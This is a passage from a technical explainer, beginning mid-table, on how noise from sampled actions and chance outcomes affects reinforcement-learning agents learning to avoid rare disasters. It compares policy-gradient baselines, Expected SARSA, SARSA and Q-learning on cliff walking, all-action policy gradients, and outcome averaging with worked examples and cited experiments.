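| All-action policy gradient with a critic | The current action | The policy and estimated action values | It moves the noise into the critic |
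| Averaging over outcomes | The environment's outcomes | The probability and size of each outcome | Yes, if the probabilities are right |
| Partial averaging, as in Lee and colleagues | Part of the environment's state | A formula for updating that part | Only if the disaster depends on that part |
| Importance weighting | Nothing | True and sampling probabilities | It can reduce the noise a great deal |

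If the agent's own slip causes the disaster, methods that average over actions can remove the noise from the actions they cover. For example, Expected SARSA removes the noise from a slip in the next action, and an all-action policy gradient removes it for the current action.

### Can noise change what the agent finally learns?

In standard optimization theory, noise mainly slows learning. In reinforcement learning, one bad update can also lead to others, because the policy collects its own data. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) tested whether variance alone explains the results. They used a three-action *bandit*, a problem in which each trial is a single choice, with rewards fixed at 1, 0.7 and 0.

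Chung and colleagues trained the policy with the *natural policy gradient*, a variant that divides the update for the chosen action by that action's probability. They compared the minimum-variance baseline with baselines 0.5 higher and 0.5 lower. The higher and lower baselines have equal variance. All 15 runs with the higher baseline reached the best action, but some runs with each of the other two settled on the action that paid 0.7. Chung and colleagues proved that in this bandit the minimum-variance baseline can leave the policy permanently on the wrong action, while a different baseline with more variance always leads it to the right one.

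An update raises the probability of the chosen action whenever its reward is above the baseline. A low baseline therefore reinforces almost anything the agent tries, which Chung and colleagues call "committal" behavior. In a bandit with payoffs of 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1, between 5% and 22% of runs ended on the worse action, with more failures at larger step sizes. The agent with the lowest baseline also got stuck in a grid of four rooms with goals worth 0.3, 0.6 and 1, and reached none of them. Chung and colleagues proved that keeping every action's probability high enough during data collection, and correcting with importance weights, prevents permanent failure in bandits.

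*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) compares exact gradients with gradients estimated from one sampled action. It studies softmax policies, which give each action a score and make its probability proportional to the exponential of that score. One of the methods it compares, the normalized policy gradient, divides the gradient by its length.

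| Method | With exact gradients | With sampled actions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | Reaches the best action, with error shrinking as 1/t | Reaches the best action |
| Natural policy gradient | Reaches it exponentially fast | Can settle permanently on a worse action |
| Normalized policy gradient | Reaches it exponentially fast | Can settle permanently on a worse action |

Mei and colleagues explain the difference by imagining that the agent keeps drawing the same action forever. Under the ordinary method, the chance of trying anything else would shrink in proportion to 1/t, slowly enough that the agent is certain to try something else eventually. Under the two faster methods, that chance shrinks exponentially, so the agent may never try another action. They prove that, for a broad class of methods without outside information, learning faster than 1/t carries some risk of permanent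 failure.

Every action in this analysis had a fixed reward, so all of the noise came from the agent's choices. An all-action update with correct values would remove that noise and give the exact gradient. This supports averaging over actions, but the update requires the values of actions that the agent has stopped trying.

The two jobs differ from these bandits in that an agent can't stay stuck on the fast job forever, because it will eventually have a disaster. It can still stay stuck there for an entire training run. An agent can get stuck on the safe job permanently, since the reward is always 1. An agent trained with the natural policy gradient and a low baseline could therefore miss out on the fast job without ever having had a disaster, even in the version with a loss of 500, where the fast job is worth taking.

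Mei and colleagues suggest running a fast method several times and keeping the best run. When disasters are rare, this can backfire, because the agent with the highest test score may be one that takes the fast job and happened to avoid disaster during testing.

### Later results with noisy rewards

More recent work allows rewards to vary, as they do in the fast job. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that the natural policy gradient reaches the best action if the baseline is the policy's true average reward and the learning rate is suitably small. The baseline works by making the updates less aggressive, not by reducing their variance, which is still unbounded. But an agent would have to estimate that baseline, and before the first disaster its estimate would be too high.

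The ordinary policy gradient needs less noise reduction. In *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023) proved that it reaches the best action with a small constant learning rate. *Small steps no more* (2025) extends the result to any constant learning rate. Both proofs assume that rewards are bounded and that no two actions have the same average reward. The two jobs meet these conditions, so an agent trained with sampled updates will eventually choose the safe job.

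"Eventually" can be a very long time. Researchers measure the reward lost while learning as *regret*, the total shortfall compared with always taking the best action. *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for bandits?* (Baudry, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) shows that, with two actions, there is a learning-rate threshold proportional to the gap between the actions' average rewards. Regret grows only logarithmically with the number of trials when the learning rate is below this threshold, but can grow much faster above it.

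With more actions, the learning rate may have to be far smaller. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) studied a continuous-time version of the algorithm with a best action, a close second and several much worse ones. As the bad actions lose probability, the top two gain it, but noise determines which gains more. Unless the learning rate is about as small as the square of the gap, the algorithm settles on one of the two at random and may keep the wrong one for the whole training run. *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) proved that a learning rate on that scale, with an extra logarithmic factor, keeps regret low in the ordinary step-by-step algorithm.

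Whether a gap is small depends on the noise. The jobs' averages differ by 4, but the fast job's standard deviation is 158, so the gap is only about 0.025 standard deviations, and the square of that is about 0.0006. These figures are a rough guide because Lattimore's first analysis assumes bell-shaped noise, which is very different from one huge loss in a thousand trials.

One step in the 2023 proof by Mei, Zhong and colleagues requires a learning rate below 2/(9R), where R is the size of the largest possible reward or loss. For the two jobs, that limit is about 0.00004. At that rate, an agent that starts out equally likely to choose either job and follows the average path takes about 300,000 trials, including about 16 disasters, to reduce its probability of choosing the fast job to 1%. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, so a larger rate might also work. Exact updates have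 no noise to control, and at a learning rate of 0.1 the same change takes about 135 updates.

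## Does Expected SARSA avoid disasters better than SARSA?

Expected SARSA can learn to avoid a disaster after fewer accidents than SARSA, but only when the agent's own random moves cause the accidents. If the environment causes them, as in the fast job, Expected SARSA's averaging over the agent's next action gives no protection. Most of the evidence comes from a test problem in which an agent walks beside a cliff, and the published experiments report reward rather than how often the agent fell.

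### Three rules at the edge of a cliff

SARSA, Expected SARSA and Q-learning all estimate Q(S, A), the value of taking action A in state S. Each is a form of the temporal-difference update:

SARSA: Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + α [R + γQ(S′, A′) − Q(S, A)]

Expected SARSA: Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + α [R + γ Σₐ π(a|S′)Q(S′, a) − Q(S, A)]

Q-learning: Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + α [R + γ maxₐ Q(S′, a) − Q(S, A)]

The rules differ only in the value they give to the next state, S′. SARSA uses the estimate for the action A′ that the agent takes next, and is named after the sequence S, A, R, S′, A′. Expected SARSA averages the estimates for every action the agent could take next, and Q-learning uses the highest estimate. The reward plus the discounted value of the next state is the update's *target*.

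In Sutton and Barto's cliff-walking task, an agent crosses a grid from a start square to a goal, with a cliff along the edge between them. Each step gives a reward of −1. Stepping off the cliff gives a reward of −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The agent moves in the direction with the highest estimated value, except that on 10% of steps it picks one of the four directions at random. It therefore chooses the highest-valued direction 92.5% of the time and each of the others 2.5% of the time.

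Suppose the agent steps right along the edge and lands on a square ten steps from the goal. There is no discounting, and the estimates for the new square assume no further random moves. Going right again is worth −10, and going up or left is worth −12. Going down is worth −113, which is −100 for the fall plus −13 for the walk from the start to the goal. The three rules give these targets for the step the agent just took.

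| Rule | Target |
|---|---|
| SARSA | −11 (92.5%), −13 (5%) or −114 (2.5%) |
| Expected SARSA | −13.675 (always) |
| Q-learning | −11 (always) |

SARSA's targets also average −13.675, but most of them leave out the danger and a few greatly exaggerate it.

Expected SARSA also needs fewer falls than SARSA. Both rules need one fall to learn that stepping down from a square is bad. SARSA needs a second fall from the same square to learn that the square is dangerous to approach. This is because it uses the −114 only when the agent has already chosen to step down again, so the agent falls just after that update. Expected SARSA needs only the first fall, because it gives stepping down a weight of 2.5% on every later visit. With a step size of 1, the next visit lowers the value of the step along the edge to −13.675. Moving up a row takes two extra steps and is worth −13, so the agent would already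 turn away from the cliff.

Neither rule can take account of a fall that has never happened. If all estimates start at 0 and the agent has never stepped down from that square, Expected SARSA includes a 0 for stepping down in its average. Its target is then −10.85, which makes the edge look slightly better than it would be with no random moves.

### Where the lower variance comes from

Expected SARSA's updates have the same average as SARSA's but a lower variance, as van Seijen, van Hasselt and colleagues (2009) proved in *A Theoretical and Empirical Analysis of Expected Sarsa*. The derivation also appears in van Hasselt's dissertation, *Insights in Reinforcement Learning* (2011). Variance is the average square minus the squared average. Because the two rules have the same average, only the average squares differ, and the variance of the next state's value falls by:

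Σₛ′ P(s′) [Σₐ π(a|s′)Q(s′, a)² − (Σₐ π(a|s′)Q(s′, a))²]

P(s′) is the probability that the next state is s′. The expression in brackets is the variance of the next action's value, the part that the law of total variance attributes to the agent's choice. For the step along the cliff, it is about 258.

The gain is large when the agent explores a lot and its actions differ greatly in value. It is zero when the agent never explores or when all the next actions have the same value. The reward doesn't appear in the formula because both rules sample it. Both also sample the next state.

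In a deterministic environment, the same action in the same state always produces the same reward and next state. Expected SARSA's target then has no noise, so the agent can use a step size of 1, which replaces the old estimate with the target. SARSA needs a smaller step size to average over its own random moves. At a step size of 1, its estimate for the step along the edge would jump to −114 after one slip and usually return to −11 on the next try.

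### What the experiments measured

Van Seijen and colleagues compared the three rules on cliff walking with 10% exploration and step sizes from 0.1 to 1. They measured early performance as the average return over the first 100 episodes, using 50,000 runs. They measured late performance as the average return over 100,000 episodes, using 10 runs.

Early in training, Expected SARSA earned the most at every step size. It did best at a step size of 1, while SARSA and Q-learning did best at smaller ones. Over 100,000 episodes, the returns of Expected SARSA and Q-learning no longer depended on the step size, while SARSA came close to Expected SARSA only at 0.1. At large step sizes, SARSA's estimates diverged, and its average return over 100,000 episodes was worse than over the first 100.

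These results measure only reward, as does Sutton and Barto's comparison of SARSA and Q-learning over 500 episodes, in which Q-learning learned the shortest path but earned less than SARSA during training. We can, however, calculate how often an agent falls on a given path. On the usual grid of 4 rows and 12 columns, an agent that follows the cliff edge with 10% exploration falls about 0.3 times per episode and averages a return of about −46. An agent that stays one row further away falls about 0.04 times and averages about −21. Most of its falls happen at the start square, which is next to the cliff on either path.

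SARSA and Expected SARSA both learn a detour, so a difference between their returns could come from falls or from wasted steps. The returns alone don't show how many falls Expected SARSA prevented.

Lower variance doesn't always produce better results, even when outcomes aren't random. Van Hasselt tested both rules on mountain car, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Late in training, SARSA scored 181.5 and Expected SARSA 200.7 (lower is better). Van Hasselt suggests that SARSA's noisier updates may have helped, because performance depended heavily on when the car first reached the goal by accident.

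### Why Q-learning walks along the edge

The agents choose different paths because their methods evaluate different policies, not because of averaging. SARSA samples the next action and Expected SARSA averages over it, but both learn the detour because they evaluate the policy the agent is following, including its random moves. Q-learning evaluates a policy that always takes the best action, and since that policy makes no random moves, it can follow the edge safely.

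Expected SARSA can be made to learn the edge path too. The probabilities in its average can come from a policy other than the one the agent is following. If that policy always takes the highest-valued action, the average becomes a maximum and, as Sutton and Barto point out, the rule is exactly Q-learning.

Which path is better depends on how often the agent will slip. With 10% exploration, passing ten squares beside the cliff carries an expected penalty of about 25 from falls (10 × 0.025 × 100), while moving one row away adds two steps. The edge path is better only when exploration is below about 1%. If the agent stops exploring after training, the edge is safe and Q-learning has found the better policy, but the detour is better if something else can still make the agent slip.

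### Averaging over several steps

One-step rules spread information about a disaster back one square at a time. Multi-step rules spread it faster because each update uses several rewards. *Tree backup* is a multi-step extension of Expected SARSA that averages over the agent's actions at every step. It follows the path the agent took, but multiplies each later prediction error by the probabilities of the actions that led to it. For the actions not taken, it uses their current value estimates.

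Suppose the agent has never fallen from the square in the earlier example and now slips. The fall is 113 worse than the initial estimate of 0. Multi-step SARSA subtracts the full 113 from the target for the previous step. Tree backup first multiplies it by 2.5%, so the target drops by about 2.8, which is the right amount for a slip of that probability.

The Q(σ) algorithm mixes the two approaches. At σ = 1 it samples each action, as SARSA does, and at σ = 0 it averages over the actions, as tree backup does. De Asis, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tested it in *Multi-Step Reinforcement Learning* (2017) on "mountain cliff", a version of mountain car in which driving over the top of the left hill carries a penalty of 100 and returns the car to the valley. They trained each algorithm in 500 runs of 500 episodes, with 10% exploration and the best step size they found for it. Each average below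 covers all episodes up to the stated point.

| Algorithm | Average return, first 50 episodes | Average return, all 500 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-step SARSA (σ = 1) | −447.3 | −173.2 |
| Q(σ) with σ = 0.5 | −398.0 | −167.9 |
| Q(σ) with σ falling from 1 toward 0 | −406.3 | −163.7 |

These figures are returns, so they don't show how often the agent fell. Over 500 episodes, the best and worst rows differ by 9.5 per episode, which could mean one fewer fall in every ten episodes or slightly quicker drives. De Asis and colleagues left out multi-step Expected SARSA, which averages only over the last action, because it performed much like multi-step SARSA.

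They attributed the success of intermediate σ to a trade-off between bias and variance. Daley and Chan (2022), in *Adaptive Tree Backup Algorithms for Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the one-step algorithm has no such trade-off. If V₁ is the variance of SARSA's update and V₀ that of Expected SARSA's, the variance of Q(σ) is:

V₀ + σ²(V₁ − V₀)

This is lowest at σ = 0, and σ doesn't affect the average update. Daley and Chan suggest that sampling helps early in training because Expected SARSA includes meaningless initial estimates for actions the agent hasn't tried, while sampled actions are more likely to be ones it has tried. In their two small test problems, σ = 0 was the best fixed setting. A rule that ignored untried actions learned significantly faster than every other method they tested except σ = 0. That rule wouldn't reveal the danger of stepping off a cliff,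 because it gives an untried step no weight.

### Planning for the worst next action

A robust variant gives extra weight to the worst action. Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains*, assume that an attacker or a fault takes control of the agent with probability κ and picks the action with the lowest estimate. Their version of Expected SARSA uses this target:

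R + γ[(1 − κ) Σₐ π(a|S′)Q(S′, a) + κ minₐ Q(S′, a)]

With κ = 0.1, the target for the step along the cliff drops from −13.675 to about −23.7. The agent can learn this without experiencing an attack, but it needs to know κ and have a realistic estimate for the worst action, which in cliff walking comes from its own falls.

Klima and colleagues repeated the cliff-walking comparison in three settings: no interference, a random action on 10% of steps, and the worst action on 10% of steps. They averaged early returns over 300 runs and late returns over 10. Early in training, the robust rules did better than the ordinary ones, especially under attack. Late in training, the robust rules beat SARSA and Q-learning and did at least as well as Expected SARSA.

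Klima and colleagues also trained the agents without attacks and then attacked them on between 0.1% and 20% of steps. On cliff walking, the robust rules were sometimes no better than SARSA or Expected SARSA, which they attribute to the small number of safe paths on the grid. On a grid with puddles and more routes, the robust version of Q-learning did best at every attack rate. Even with attacks on 0.1% of steps, it found a path as short as Q-learning's but further from the puddles. The robust rules also beat the others in most cases when κ was wrong.

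Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing rare disasters, and its result is encouraging. But the agent was given the probability of an attack, and each attack used one of the agent's own actions. In the fast job, none of the agent's actions triggers the loss, so taking the minimum over them wouldn't reveal it.

### When the environment causes the fall

The agent falls off the cliff through its own action, as when it presses the wrong button in the earlier version of the fast job, so the policy gives the probability of a fall.

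Suppose instead that the agent has stopped exploring, but a gust of wind blows it off the edge on 2.5% of its steps there. With the same estimates as before, the target is −11 after a normal step and −113 after a gust. Its variance is about 254, nearly the same as the noise that Expected SARSA removed earlier. Averaging over actions removes none of it this time, because the three rules have the same target when the agent always takes the highest-valued action. They all need a small step size to average over the gusts. With enough experience, they also all learn the detour, including Q-learning, because the wind can blow an agent off the edge even if it never explores.

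Van Hasselt's experiments with noisy rewards fit this account. On a small grid, every step before the goal gave +100 or −100 with equal probability. After 10,000 steps of training, SARSA's policies earned an average of 10.19 per step and Expected SARSA's earned 10.34, out of a possible 20. The standard errors were above 0.4, so the difference could easily be chance. When the rewards were +90 or −110, SARSA was slightly ahead, with 10.52 against 10.38. These losses were common, though, so the experiments don't test how either rule handles rare ones.

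Multi-step versions have the same limit. *Expected Sarsa(λ) with Control Variate for Variance Reduction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) adds a correction that reduces the noise from sampled actions. The paper's formula for the remaining variance still includes the randomness of the reward and the next state, however accurate the action values are.

SARSA and Expected SARSA make the same update for the fast job, because the trial ends after one reward and there is no next action to average over. A step size of 1 is ideal beside a motionless cliff, but here it would set the job's estimated value to its latest reward. The fast job would then look better than the safe one after 999 of every 1,000 tries.

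## Do all-action policy gradients help when the dangerous action is rarely taken?

An all-action policy gradient can steer an agent away from a dangerous action it rarely takes if the critic already estimates accurately how bad that action is. If the critic has to learn this from the agent's own accidents, the method may prevent no more accidents than REINFORCE and can even allow more. The main tests of all-action methods don't include rare disasters, so the argument for using these methods to avoid them is theoretical.

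### From the theorem to the update

The value of a state is V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) q(s, a). A small change in θ alters this sum in two ways, because it shifts the policy's probabilities in this state and changes what the agent does later:

∇V(s) = Σₐ q(s, a) ∇π(a|s) + Σₐ π(a|s) ∇q(s, a)

The immediate reward for an action doesn't depend on θ, so ∇q(s, a) is the discounted average of ∇V at the next state. That gradient splits into the same two sums, and so does the one after it. Repeating the substitution leaves only the sum over ∇π(a|s), added up over every state the agent visits, which is the policy-gradient theorem. An all-action update computes this sum at each visited state S, with a critic's estimates Q in place of the true values:

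θ ← θ + α Σₐ Q(S, a) ∇π(a|S)

The sum over actions is exact whenever the actions can be listed, whether they are two buttons or every word in a language model's vocabulary. *Mean Actor-Critic* points out that the sum also needs no baseline. The action probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to 0, and subtracting the same constant from every action's value doesn't change the sum.

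REINFORCE divides by the probability of the action taken, so an action with a probability of 1% gets a weight of 100 on visits when the agent takes it and zero on the others.

### A button pressed once in a hundred visits

In the version of the fast job where the agent's own slip causes the disaster, the agent has accepted the job and must press a button. It presses the right button, worth 2, on 99% of visits and the wrong button, worth −4,998, on the other 1%. The parameter θ now controls the probability of pressing the wrong button. Raising θ increases that probability at a rate of 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 and lowers the probability of pressing the right button at the same rate.

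If the critic's values for both actions are correct, the all-action update is (−4,998)(0.0099) − (2)(0.0099) = −49.5 at every visit. REINFORCE has the same average update, but it moves θ by −4,948 on the one visit in 100 when the agent presses the wrong button and by −0.02 on each of the others.

Over 100 visits with a step size of 0.001, the all-action agent's chance of pressing the wrong button falls to about 1 in 600 in every run, and it has 0.36 accidents on average. In 37% of runs, the REINFORCE agent never presses the wrong button, and its chance of doing so stays at 1%. In the rest, a single accident cuts the chance to about 1 in 14,000. Across all runs, the REINFORCE agent averages 0.64 accidents.

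Averaging therefore makes learned aversion more consistent between runs and, in this example, prevents almost half of the accidents. But the push away from the dangerous action weakens as the action becomes rarer. At a probability of 1 in 10,000, the push is only −0.5 per visit, so the all-action agent keeps improving, but ever more slowly.

### Expected policy gradients

Many robots choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to turn a motor, so the sum becomes an integral. Ciosek and Whiteson called their method for computing it "expected policy gradients". It usually assumes a Gaussian policy, which draws each action from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ.

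Sampling is especially noisy with such a policy. A single-action update for μ multiplies the action's value by (a − μ)/σ², which grows with the distance from the mean, so the rarest actions produce the largest updates. Ciosek and Whiteson show that much of this variance remains whatever baseline the agent uses.

Ciosek and Whiteson (2018), in *Expected Policy Gradients for Reinforcement Learning*, prove that integrating over actions always lowers the variance if the single-action update varies with the action in every state. Both estimates use the same critic and have the same mean, so their variances can differ only through their average squares. The proof writes each average square as a discounted total along the agent's path. The two totals match except that the single-action total has an extra term in each state, the variance over actions. The result assumes that the agent can compute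 the integral exactly.

If the policy is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the critic is quadratic in the action, Q(a) = Aa² + Ba + C, then the average value over actions has an exact formula, A(μ² + σ²) + Bμ + C. The updates for μ and σ are its derivatives, 2Aμ + B and 2Aσ. A and B can depend on the state in any way, so a neural network can compute them.

For other critics, Ciosek and Whiteson fit a quadratic around the mean action μ. The update for μ is then the critic's slope at μ, as in *deterministic policy gradients* (DPG), an earlier method whose policy picks a single action in each state.

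This approximation can miss a rare danger even when the critic is perfect. Suppose μ is 0, σ is 1, and every action is worth 2 except the highest 1%, which are worth −4,998. The true gradient for μ is about −133, which pushes the policy strongly away from the dangerous actions. But the critic is flat around the mean, so its slope and curvature there are zero, and so is the approximate update.

A more flexible critic could avoid this. *Fourier Policy Gradients* (Fellows, Ciosek and Whiteson, 2018) derived exact integrals for critics built from waves or from radial basis functions, which are bumps centered on chosen points. A critic made of bumps could represent a narrow danger far from the mean and still give an exact average. The paper's experiment used a wave-based critic on a simple turntable problem, so it didn't test this.

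### Averaging or exploration?

Expected policy gradients also include a rule for how much to explore. The agent sets the spread of its actions to σ₀e^(cH), where H is the critic's curvature at the mean action and σ₀ and c are constants. It therefore explores little at a sharp peak in value, where H is negative, and a lot in a valley, where H is positive. The experiments used σ₀ = 0.2 and c = 1, which gives a spread of 0.2 where the critic is flat and about 0.03 at a peak with a curvature of −2.

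Ciosek and Whiteson tested their method on simulated control tasks. The longer paper's abstract mentions six, but its experiments section lists five. They compared the method with DPG and with ordinary single-action policy gradients, both of which explored with a standard kind of random noise. Their method performed much better than DPG overall, and its final scores varied less between runs on three tasks.

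| Task | Standard deviation between runs, DPG | Standard deviation between runs, expected policy gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 1,336 | 1,056 |
| Inverted pendulum | 291 | 0 |
| Reacher | 1.22 | 0.13 |
| Walker | 544 | 762 |
| Inverted double pendulum | 922 | 226 |

The differences for the half-cheetah and the walker are within the margin of error.

These gains over DPG come from exploration, because the two methods update the mean in the same way and, according to Ciosek and Whiteson, differ in practice only in how they explore. The comparison between DPG and the single-action method is better evidence about averaging, since both used the same kind of exploration noise. The single-action method solved only the inverted pendulum reasonably quickly, made slow progress on the half-cheetah and failed on the other three tasks. Ciosek and Whiteson attribute this to its noisy gradients.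 On the inverted pendulum, though, the gradient noise helped at first as a crude form of exploration, but the agent later lost much of what it had learned.

None of these scores measures how well the agent avoids rare actions. In the test runs, the agent always took its mean action, so an action from the tail of the bell curve could not cause an accident.

### Tests with lists and samples of actions

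*Mean Actor-Critic* tested the exact sum on tasks with few actions. On Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the all-action method averaged 178.3 over 100 runs, against 157.4 for the best single-action method and 109.5 for REINFORCE. On Lunar Lander, it scored about the same as the best single-action method (163.5 and 162.8).

The Atari experiments better isolate the effect of averaging over actions, because the all-action agent and the single-action agent, advantage actor-critic, used the same network and differed only in how they updated the policy. Each agent had five training runs on each of six games. Their scores were close in four games, but the all-action agent did worse in Pong and Q*bert. In Pong it averaged 10.6 against 18.0. Four of its five runs scored between 14.7 and 20.5, but the fifth scored −20.1, about as badly as random play, so lower gradient variance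 didn't prevent a run from failing completely. The Q*bert gap came from one lucky advantage actor-critic run.

With a continuous range of actions, an agent can also estimate the integral numerically. Petit and colleagues tried evenly spaced actions and random samples from the policy. They mostly used random samples, because the number of evenly spaced points needed grows exponentially with the number of motors, and even spacing gave no interesting improvement in the simple pendulum task. They trained agents on an inverted pendulum, a reaching arm and a one-legged hopper, with 25 random starts per task. The all-action agents learned faster and performed better than REINFORCE with a baseline, which differed only in its gradient.

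As the number of sampled actions rose from 1 to 512, the gradient error on the pendulum fell toward the minimum set by the critic. Agents with less gradient error also needed fewer steps to solve the task.

Sampling actions reintroduces some of the randomness that the exact sum removes. If the policy chooses an action 1% of the time, eight samples have only an 8% chance of including it, while 512 have a 99% chance but take more computation. Evenly spaced actions would include at least one in a dangerous region, however rarely the policy chose it, as long as the region was wider than the spacing.

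The benefit also depends on how much of the noise comes from the agent's choices. On a task in which the agent moves a point around a plane for 100 steps, Tucker and colleagues found that the current action contributed much less noise than the path that followed. But in *On Many-Actions Policy Gradient*, Nauman and Cygan (2022) attribute about 90% of the variance in six simulated control tasks to the policy's choices. The results are compatible because Nauman and Cygan treat the action values as known, which leaves out the noise in the returns. Once the agent has good estimates of the action values, averaging over actions can remove most of the remaining noise.

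### When the critic has never seen the disaster

An agent lacks accurate action values before its first accident. If the critic starts by valuing both buttons at 2, for example, the all-action update is zero at every visit until the agent presses the wrong button.

Even if the critic learns the true value from that one accident, the all-action agent now does worse than REINFORCE. Over 100 visits, it averages 0.79 accidents, compared with 0.64 for REINFORCE and 0.36 for the all-action agent that knew the values from the start. REINFORCE takes one huge step after the accident, while the all-action agent takes a small step at each later visit and can have another accident in the meantime. The huge step helps here because pressing the wrong button is never worthwhile, but in a neural network it could also damage other behavior.

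Chance outcomes make the critic harder to train. If the environment causes the disaster and the agent takes the fast job on 1% of visits, the disaster occurs once in 100,000 visits on average. Until the first disaster, every all-action update pushes the agent slightly toward the fast job.

A wrong critic biases the gradient, but the squared bias can't exceed Mε, the floor in the error bound from Petit and colleagues. Here M is the largest squared size of ∇π/π, and ε is again the critic's average squared error. With small enough steps, the policy improves on average whenever Mε is below the gradient's squared size.

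For the two buttons, M is about 1. The critic is wrong by 5,000 on 1% of visits, so ε is 250,000, while the squared gradient is about 2,450. The bound is therefore about 100 times too large to guarantee improvement. The actual bias is +49.5, which exactly cancels the true gradient of −49.5.

A critic can also be accurate about the steps it covers and still miss a disaster that comes later. *On the Second-Order Convergence of Biased Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2023) distinguishes bias caused by the critic's approximation from bias caused by cutting each path off after a fixed number of steps in training. Averaging over all the agent's actions does not recover a loss that comes after the cutoff.

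*Mean Actor-Critic* proves that all-action and single-action methods have the same bias if they use the same critic, so averaging over actions doesn't itself create the bias. REINFORCE avoids this bias because it uses observed returns. But an all-action update relies on the critic's values for actions the agent didn't take, and *Mean Actor-Critic* notes that it may do worse than sampling when those values are poor.

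A later experiment by Nauman and Cygan supports this. They took PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy, and added eight extra actions per state, with values estimated by a critic. They tested it on 14 control tasks with 15 random starts each. The extra actions lowered the variance, but the bias they added outweighed the benefit, and the agent scored below ordinary PPO on nine of the tasks. The gradients were also unusually small, which suggests that the critic gave different actions nearly the same value. Such a critic would be little help in distinguishing a rare dangerous action from a safe one.

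### Ways to correct the critic

Nauman and Cygan's remedy was to learn a model of the environment and use it to simulate the extra actions. The model learns the environment's rules, which stay the same, whereas a critic has to track values that change whenever the policy changes. On the half-cheetah, the model-based version scored 1.82 times as much as PPO, and the version with a critic scored 0.77 times as much. The model-based version beat its rivals on 14 of 18 tasks, counting four longer tests, although some of the differences were within the margin of error. A learned model is more accurate about familiar events, but it can't predict the result of a dangerous action that nobody has tried.

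Another remedy keeps the critic and uses observed returns to correct it. Petit and colleagues suggest combining their method with *control variates*, which subtract a predictable quantity from a noisy estimate and add back its known average. For an all-action update, this gives:

Σₐ Q(S, a) ∇π(a|S) + [G − Q(S, A)] ∇π(A|S) / π(A|S)

The term in brackets is the critic's error on the action A that the agent took. On average, this correction removes the critic's bias, even if the critic is badly wrong. If the critic is right about the two buttons, the correction is zero and the update is always −49.5. If the critic assigns a value of 2 to both buttons, the sum is zero and the correction is −4,950 when the agent presses the wrong button. The agent then learns from its first accident as abruptly as a REINFORCE agent, and has about 0.64 accidents in 100 visits.

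This is a baseline that depends on the action. *Variance Reduction for Policy Gradient with Action-Dependent Factorized Baselines* (2018) makes the general argument that critics are often biased, while a baseline can lower the variance without adding bias. However, the correction brings back noise wherever the critic is wrong, and it can't reveal a danger the agent hasn't encountered.

An agent could also get the wrong button's low value from another source, such as a simulator, recorded accidents or a designer's estimate. This suits the all-action update best, because one reliable value for that button lets it produce the steady push of −49.5 without any accident. The critic would still have to retain that value during training, and neural networks tend to forget dangers that no longer appear in their training data.

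### Were any of the dangers rare?

None of the tasks in these all-action experiments contained a rare disaster. An untrained agent constantly drops the pole, crashes the lander or falls over while hopping, so it gets plenty of practice at avoiding these failures.

*SHAPO* (2026) comes closer. It proposes a method for *safe exploration*, which means learning while keeping harmful mistakes to a minimum. In a simplified setting with a Gaussian policy, its update responds more strongly than the ordinary gradient to rare unsafe actions and less strongly to rare safe ones. Adding it to existing algorithms improved safety and efficiency, and lowered the cost of the worst episodes, measured at the 80th and 95th percentiles.

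That result supports giving rare dangerous actions more weight. An all-action update gives them the same average weight as REINFORCE, so the result doesn't show that averaging alone would have helped. The 95th percentile also marks off the worst 1 in 20 episodes, which are far more common than a disaster that happens once in 1,000 tries.

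## Can the environment's own random outcomes be averaged?

The environment's random outcomes can be averaged if their probabilities are known in advance, set in a simulator or estimated from data. With correct probabilities, averaging removes the chance variation that misleads agents trained on sampled outcomes, and the few experiments that directly compare the two approaches favor averaging. Estimating from data is the least reliable option, because a learned model may leave out a rare disaster, and the average would then leave it out too.

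### Known probabilities

Let p be the probability that the fast job ends in disaster. Its average reward is 2 − 5,000p, against 1 for the safe job. If the agent picks each job half the time, the policy update that averages over both the choice and the outcome is:

(2 − 5,000p)(1/4) − (1)(1/4) = (1 − 5,000p)/4

The update is only as good as the p that goes into it.

| Assumed probability of disaster | Assumed average reward of the fast job | Change to θ |
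|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | −8 | −2.25 |
| 1 in 1,000 (correct) | −3 | −1 |
| 1 in 2,000 | −0.5 | −0.375 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 | +0.125 |

An agent learns to take the fast job if it puts the probability of disaster below 1 in 5,000, so it can underestimate that probability by a factor of up to five and still choose correctly. Overestimates do no harm here, but if the loss were 500, the fast job would be worth taking, and an agent that put the probability above 1 in 500 would wrongly refuse it. Errors in the size of the loss matter in the same way, because the probability and the loss enter the average only as a product.

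A sampled learner eventually runs into the disaster, but more training doesn't correct a wrong probability.

If the probability itself is uncertain, the agent should average over the possibilities. Suppose an expert thinks that 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 are equally likely. The average is about 1 in 2,000, which makes the fast job worth about −0.5. If the designer used a middle figure of 1 in 10,000 instead, the fast job would be valued at 1.5 and the agent would choose the wrong job.

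### Probabilities estimated from data

The simplest learned model estimates p by counting. If k of N tries end in disaster, the estimate is k/N, and the fast job's estimated value is 2 − 5,000k/N, which is exactly the average of the observed rewards. So for a one-step danger, averaging over a learned model gives the same answer as averaging the samples.

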